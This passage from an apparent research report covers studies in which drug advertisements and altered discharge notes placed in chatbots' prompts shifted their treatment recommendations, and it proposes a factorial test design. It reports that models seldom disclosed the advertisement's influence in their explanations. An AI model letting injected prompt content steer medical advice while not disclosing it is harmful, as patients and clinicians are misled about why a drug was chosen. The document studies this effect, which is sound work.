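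*AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports that the models chose the advertised drug in 35% of responses without the advertisement and 47.6% with it. The difference is uptake above the clean base rate. The case and the options were the same in both conditions, so the advertisement very probably caused the increase. Neither the discharge-note study nor the bixonimania case can establish this for its documents.

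The effect varied greatly by developer. Jeannot (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude*, reports increases of more than 20 points for all three Gemini models and 3 to 18 points for OpenAI's models, but no clear effect for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In four of the 396 pairings of 12 models with 33 cases, the share choosing the advertised drug rose from 0% to 100%. Two of these four involved dapagliflozin for heart failure.

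The shift often occurred among drugs that were all clinically appropriate, so an increase of this kind is not a drop in accuracy. Advertisements did not clearly increase recommendations of unsupported supplements or plainly inferior drugs. As with other borderline questions, a small influence can change the choice between two almost equally good drugs.

The team collected 258,559 responses, or about 650 per pairing of model and case. The responses cover only 33 cases, so the results are much less certain to hold for other patients and drugs than the number of responses suggests.

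The influence was hard to see in the answers. In a subset of responses with free-text explanations, only 29.9% mentioned the advertisement, ranging from 5% for GPT-4.1 to 56% for Claude Opus 4.6. Responses that chose the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the advertisement's arguments, compared with 19.4% for other responses. Some of this difference is expected, because a recommendation and an advertisement for the same drug will both mention its benefits. A better comparison would use explanations for choosing the same drug when the prompt had no advertisement.

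These results apply to advertisements that enter the model's prompt, since an advertisement that a website displays beside the finished answer can't change that answer. The experiment used one advertisement and one question per conversation, and did not track what doctors prescribed or patients did.

### Separating the note from the options

The advertising study changed only the advertisement, so it doesn't show whether the list of four drugs made the models easier or harder to influence. Asking the models for a recommendation in their own words, with the same case and advertisement, would test this. Adding a treatment guideline to half of the prompts would test the effect of an evidence passage.

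Discharge notes would suit the factorial design described earlier, because each altered note already has a clean version, the original. A researcher could ask the model what the patient with the bleeding esophagus should do at home if the discomfort returns. The model would answer in its own words or choose from a list that includes drinking cold milk, with or without a guideline on bleeding. The researcher would test each combination with both the original and the altered note, and record whether the model recommends the milk. Every prompt would have to include one of the notes, because it is the model's only information about the patient.
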